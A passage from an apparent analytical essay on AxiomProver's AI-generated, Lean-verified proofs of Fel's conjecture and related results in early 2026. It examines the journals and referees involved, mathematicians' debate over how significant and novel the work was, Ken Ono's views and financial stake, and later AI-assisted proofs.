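"Leading" overstates the standing of some of these journals. The *Journal of Combinatorial Theory* is one of the main journals in its field, the *Quarterly Journal* is a respected general journal, and *Archiv der Mathematik* specializes in short papers. Backlist calls them "solid", which seems about right. None is as selective as the *Annals of Mathematics*, where Ono has published several times, so he and his co-authors presumably didn't think these results belonged there.

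Ono had published in all three journals before. The *Journal of Combinatorial Theory* had printed his paper with Fel and Tewodros Amdeberhan on the polynomials Tₙ six volumes earlier, which made that journal a natural choice for the conjecture. He does not appear to have had an editorial role at any of the three, since a copy of his Wikipedia article lists only five other journals whose boards he sits on.

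The referees' reports are not public. Chen and colleagues thank the referees of the Fel paper for "helpful corrections" and the referee of the parity paper for "helpful comments", but don't describe them. A referee might have asked for some of the changes in the July version of the parity paper, such as printing the Lean statement and explaining its notation.

When a result is fully formalized, a referee has less work to do checking correctness and can concentrate on whether the theorem is new, interesting and clearly explained. None of the acknowledgements indicates that a referee ran Lean or read problem.lean. Referees can miss an earlier proof as easily as authors can. Soundararajan recognized the dead-ends theorem as Mirsky's while reading the preprint. Three other number theorists, Ken Ribet, Ashvin Swaminathan and Ila Varma, commented on the paper about partially regular primes before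 Axiom posted it, and there is no sign that any of them knew of an earlier proof.

The Fel paper is dated 3 February, and Ono's university page listed its journal citation by 25 June. This was quick, since mathematics journals often take a year or more.

Ono told Axios that, to the company's knowledge, Axiom was the first to bring into journals "in this explicit way" a conventional paper with a machine-checkable proof produced by an AI system. Mathematicians had published papers with accompanying Lean proofs for years, so the new element was that an AI system had produced the proofs.

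### Was Fel's conjecture important?

On 7 February, two days after Axiom's announcement, mathematicians and Lean users argued about this in the forum thread that Nguyễn started by asking whether the problem was "really a big deal".

Thomas Browning thought the announcement "slightly overhyped", though he found it interesting that AI was starting to tackle published conjectures. He hadn't heard of Fel, and found that the paper containing the conjecture had only six citations, five from Fel's own papers and one from Axiom. So few citations suggest that almost nobody was waiting for the answer, though they are a poor guide to how hard the conjecture was.

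The trade press judged the work very differently. Harvey (2026), in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*, wrote that AxiomProver had moved from solving known problems faster to discovering something new. The headline is misleading, because there is no evidence that anyone except Fel had tried to prove the conjecture.

Timothy Chow made that point in the thread, and thought there was too little evidence to call the conjecture either easy or hard. He also suggested that the proof might need a wider range of concepts than earlier AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. If so, this would be a sign that these systems had improved.

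Chow explained what he meant by contrasting two fictional models of a mathematician: MacGyver, the television hero who improvises with whatever is at hand, and the Borg, the *Star Trek* aliens who absorb everything they meet. He guessed that Axiom was claiming something closer to the Borg. The finished proof uses standard tools, and its main idea, replacing z with eᵗ, is neat but well within the reach of a good graduate student who worked on the problem, so it doesn't look much like either model.

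Much of the argument was about the label "theory-building", which Axiom had apparently applied to Fel's conjecture to set it apart from the Erdős problems that other AI systems had solved. Chow traced the distinction to an essay by Timothy Gowers on two cultures in mathematics, problem solvers and theory builders. He saw no sharp line between them, and objected that the announcement classified a proof by the subject area of its conjecture. He would have used the label for a new concept that changed a whole field, such as Alexander Grothendieck's schemes in algebraic geometry.

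Adam Topaz also rejected the label, calling the formalized mathematics "very very very far from" theory building. He was looking at the wrong file when he wrote this, and the proof of Fel's conjecture impressed him once he found it. His objection was to the label, though, and it also holds for the right file, because the proof introduces no new concept and builds no theory. Kevin Buzzard suggested a kinder reading, in which AxiomProver solved a problem so that Fel could build a theory.

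Buzzard was the most positive of the four. He found it interesting that a machine had answered the question with no human involvement, however easy the mathematics was. He added that anyone who thought the conjecture easy should try to prove it without looking at the published proof.

"No human involvement" is slightly overstated. People chose the problem partly because it suited Mathlib, and they wrote the definitions that AxiomProver started from. The challenge is still fair, because the conjecture had been in print since 2020 and anyone would have lost nothing by trying it.

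Browning addressed how much the theorem matters to mathematics, while Buzzard addressed whether it matters that a machine proved it. The theorem still doesn't seem to matter very much to mathematics, but the fact that a machine proved it did matter in February 2026.

### What Dawei Chen and Ono thought

Dawei Chen had a practical interest in the parity conjecture because he and Gendron had published theorems that depended on it. In *AI startup Axiom cracks four unsolved mathematical problems* (2026), a reposted news article, he says that everything "fell into place naturally" after AxiomProver's proof, and that the system found something people had overlooked. He co-authored the resulting paper, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is one of the few people who had worked on the problem. The same article wrongly calls the proof "complete, formally verified".

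Ono told Physics Today in April that, by his estimate, finding solutions takes 90% of a mathematician's mental effort but fills perhaps a third of a paper. The rest frames or repeats what the field already knows. He wanted AI to take over more of the routine work, such as writing lemmas and catching missing references, so that people could spend more time on the creative part.

The division of work in the February papers was almost the reverse. AxiomProver found the arguments, the part Ono considers most demanding, while people wrote the background and explanations without AI. The one serious mistake was a missing reference to Mirsky's 1947 note. Ono thinks searching for references is one of the jobs AI can do for mathematicians, and in the same interview he compared language models to excellent librarians.

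Ono's enthusiasm was fairly recent. He told the magazine that he had been depressed in the summer of 2025, after finding that a chatbot could discuss research in his field. He had wondered whether his career would be reduced to the last 3–5% of the effort on a theorem, the part a model couldn't look up. AxiomProver did that part too when it proved Fel's conjecture.

He also has a financial interest in how people see these results. *Physics Today* first reported that he had no equity in Axiom, then corrected the article on 1 May to say that he holds shares.

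### After the larger proofs of late 2026

In February it was still news that an AI system could take a published conjecture from a written statement to a finished Lean proof, but that soon changed. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Those problems were clearly hard, because generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them. Chow's doubt about how hard Fel's conjecture was can't be settled in the same way, since the proof is now public and nobody will attempt the problem from scratch.

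In October, Axiom's mathematicians proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis for every Dedekind zeta function (each number field has one). They showed that these functions have no zeros in a band of width 1/32. According to Axiom, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used this theorem the next day to prove that every whole number except −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root for a positive proportion of primes. A number is a primitive root for a prime if its powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by that prime.

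The company also now describes AxiomProver's part differently. Its list of selected publications from September to December describes nine papers. Eight of the descriptions credit the company or its mathematicians with the result and AxiomProver with putting it into Lean, though one also mentions "weeks of human–AI collaboration". The ninth, of a paper on the Collatz conjecture, says that AxiomProver developed the new argument autonomously, but it opens by crediting Kenny Lau with the improvement. The list doesn't show how much AI the mathematicians used to find the other proofs. Still, the February papers are unusual among Axiom's results in how much of the mathematics the company attributes to the system alone.

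None of the February theorems has had an effect like the one on Bhargava's work. A September paper on cyclotomic class groups cites the result about partially regular primes, which suggests that specialists have at least noticed it. The parity proof was useful immediately, but its only reported use is for Chen and Gendron's own theorems.
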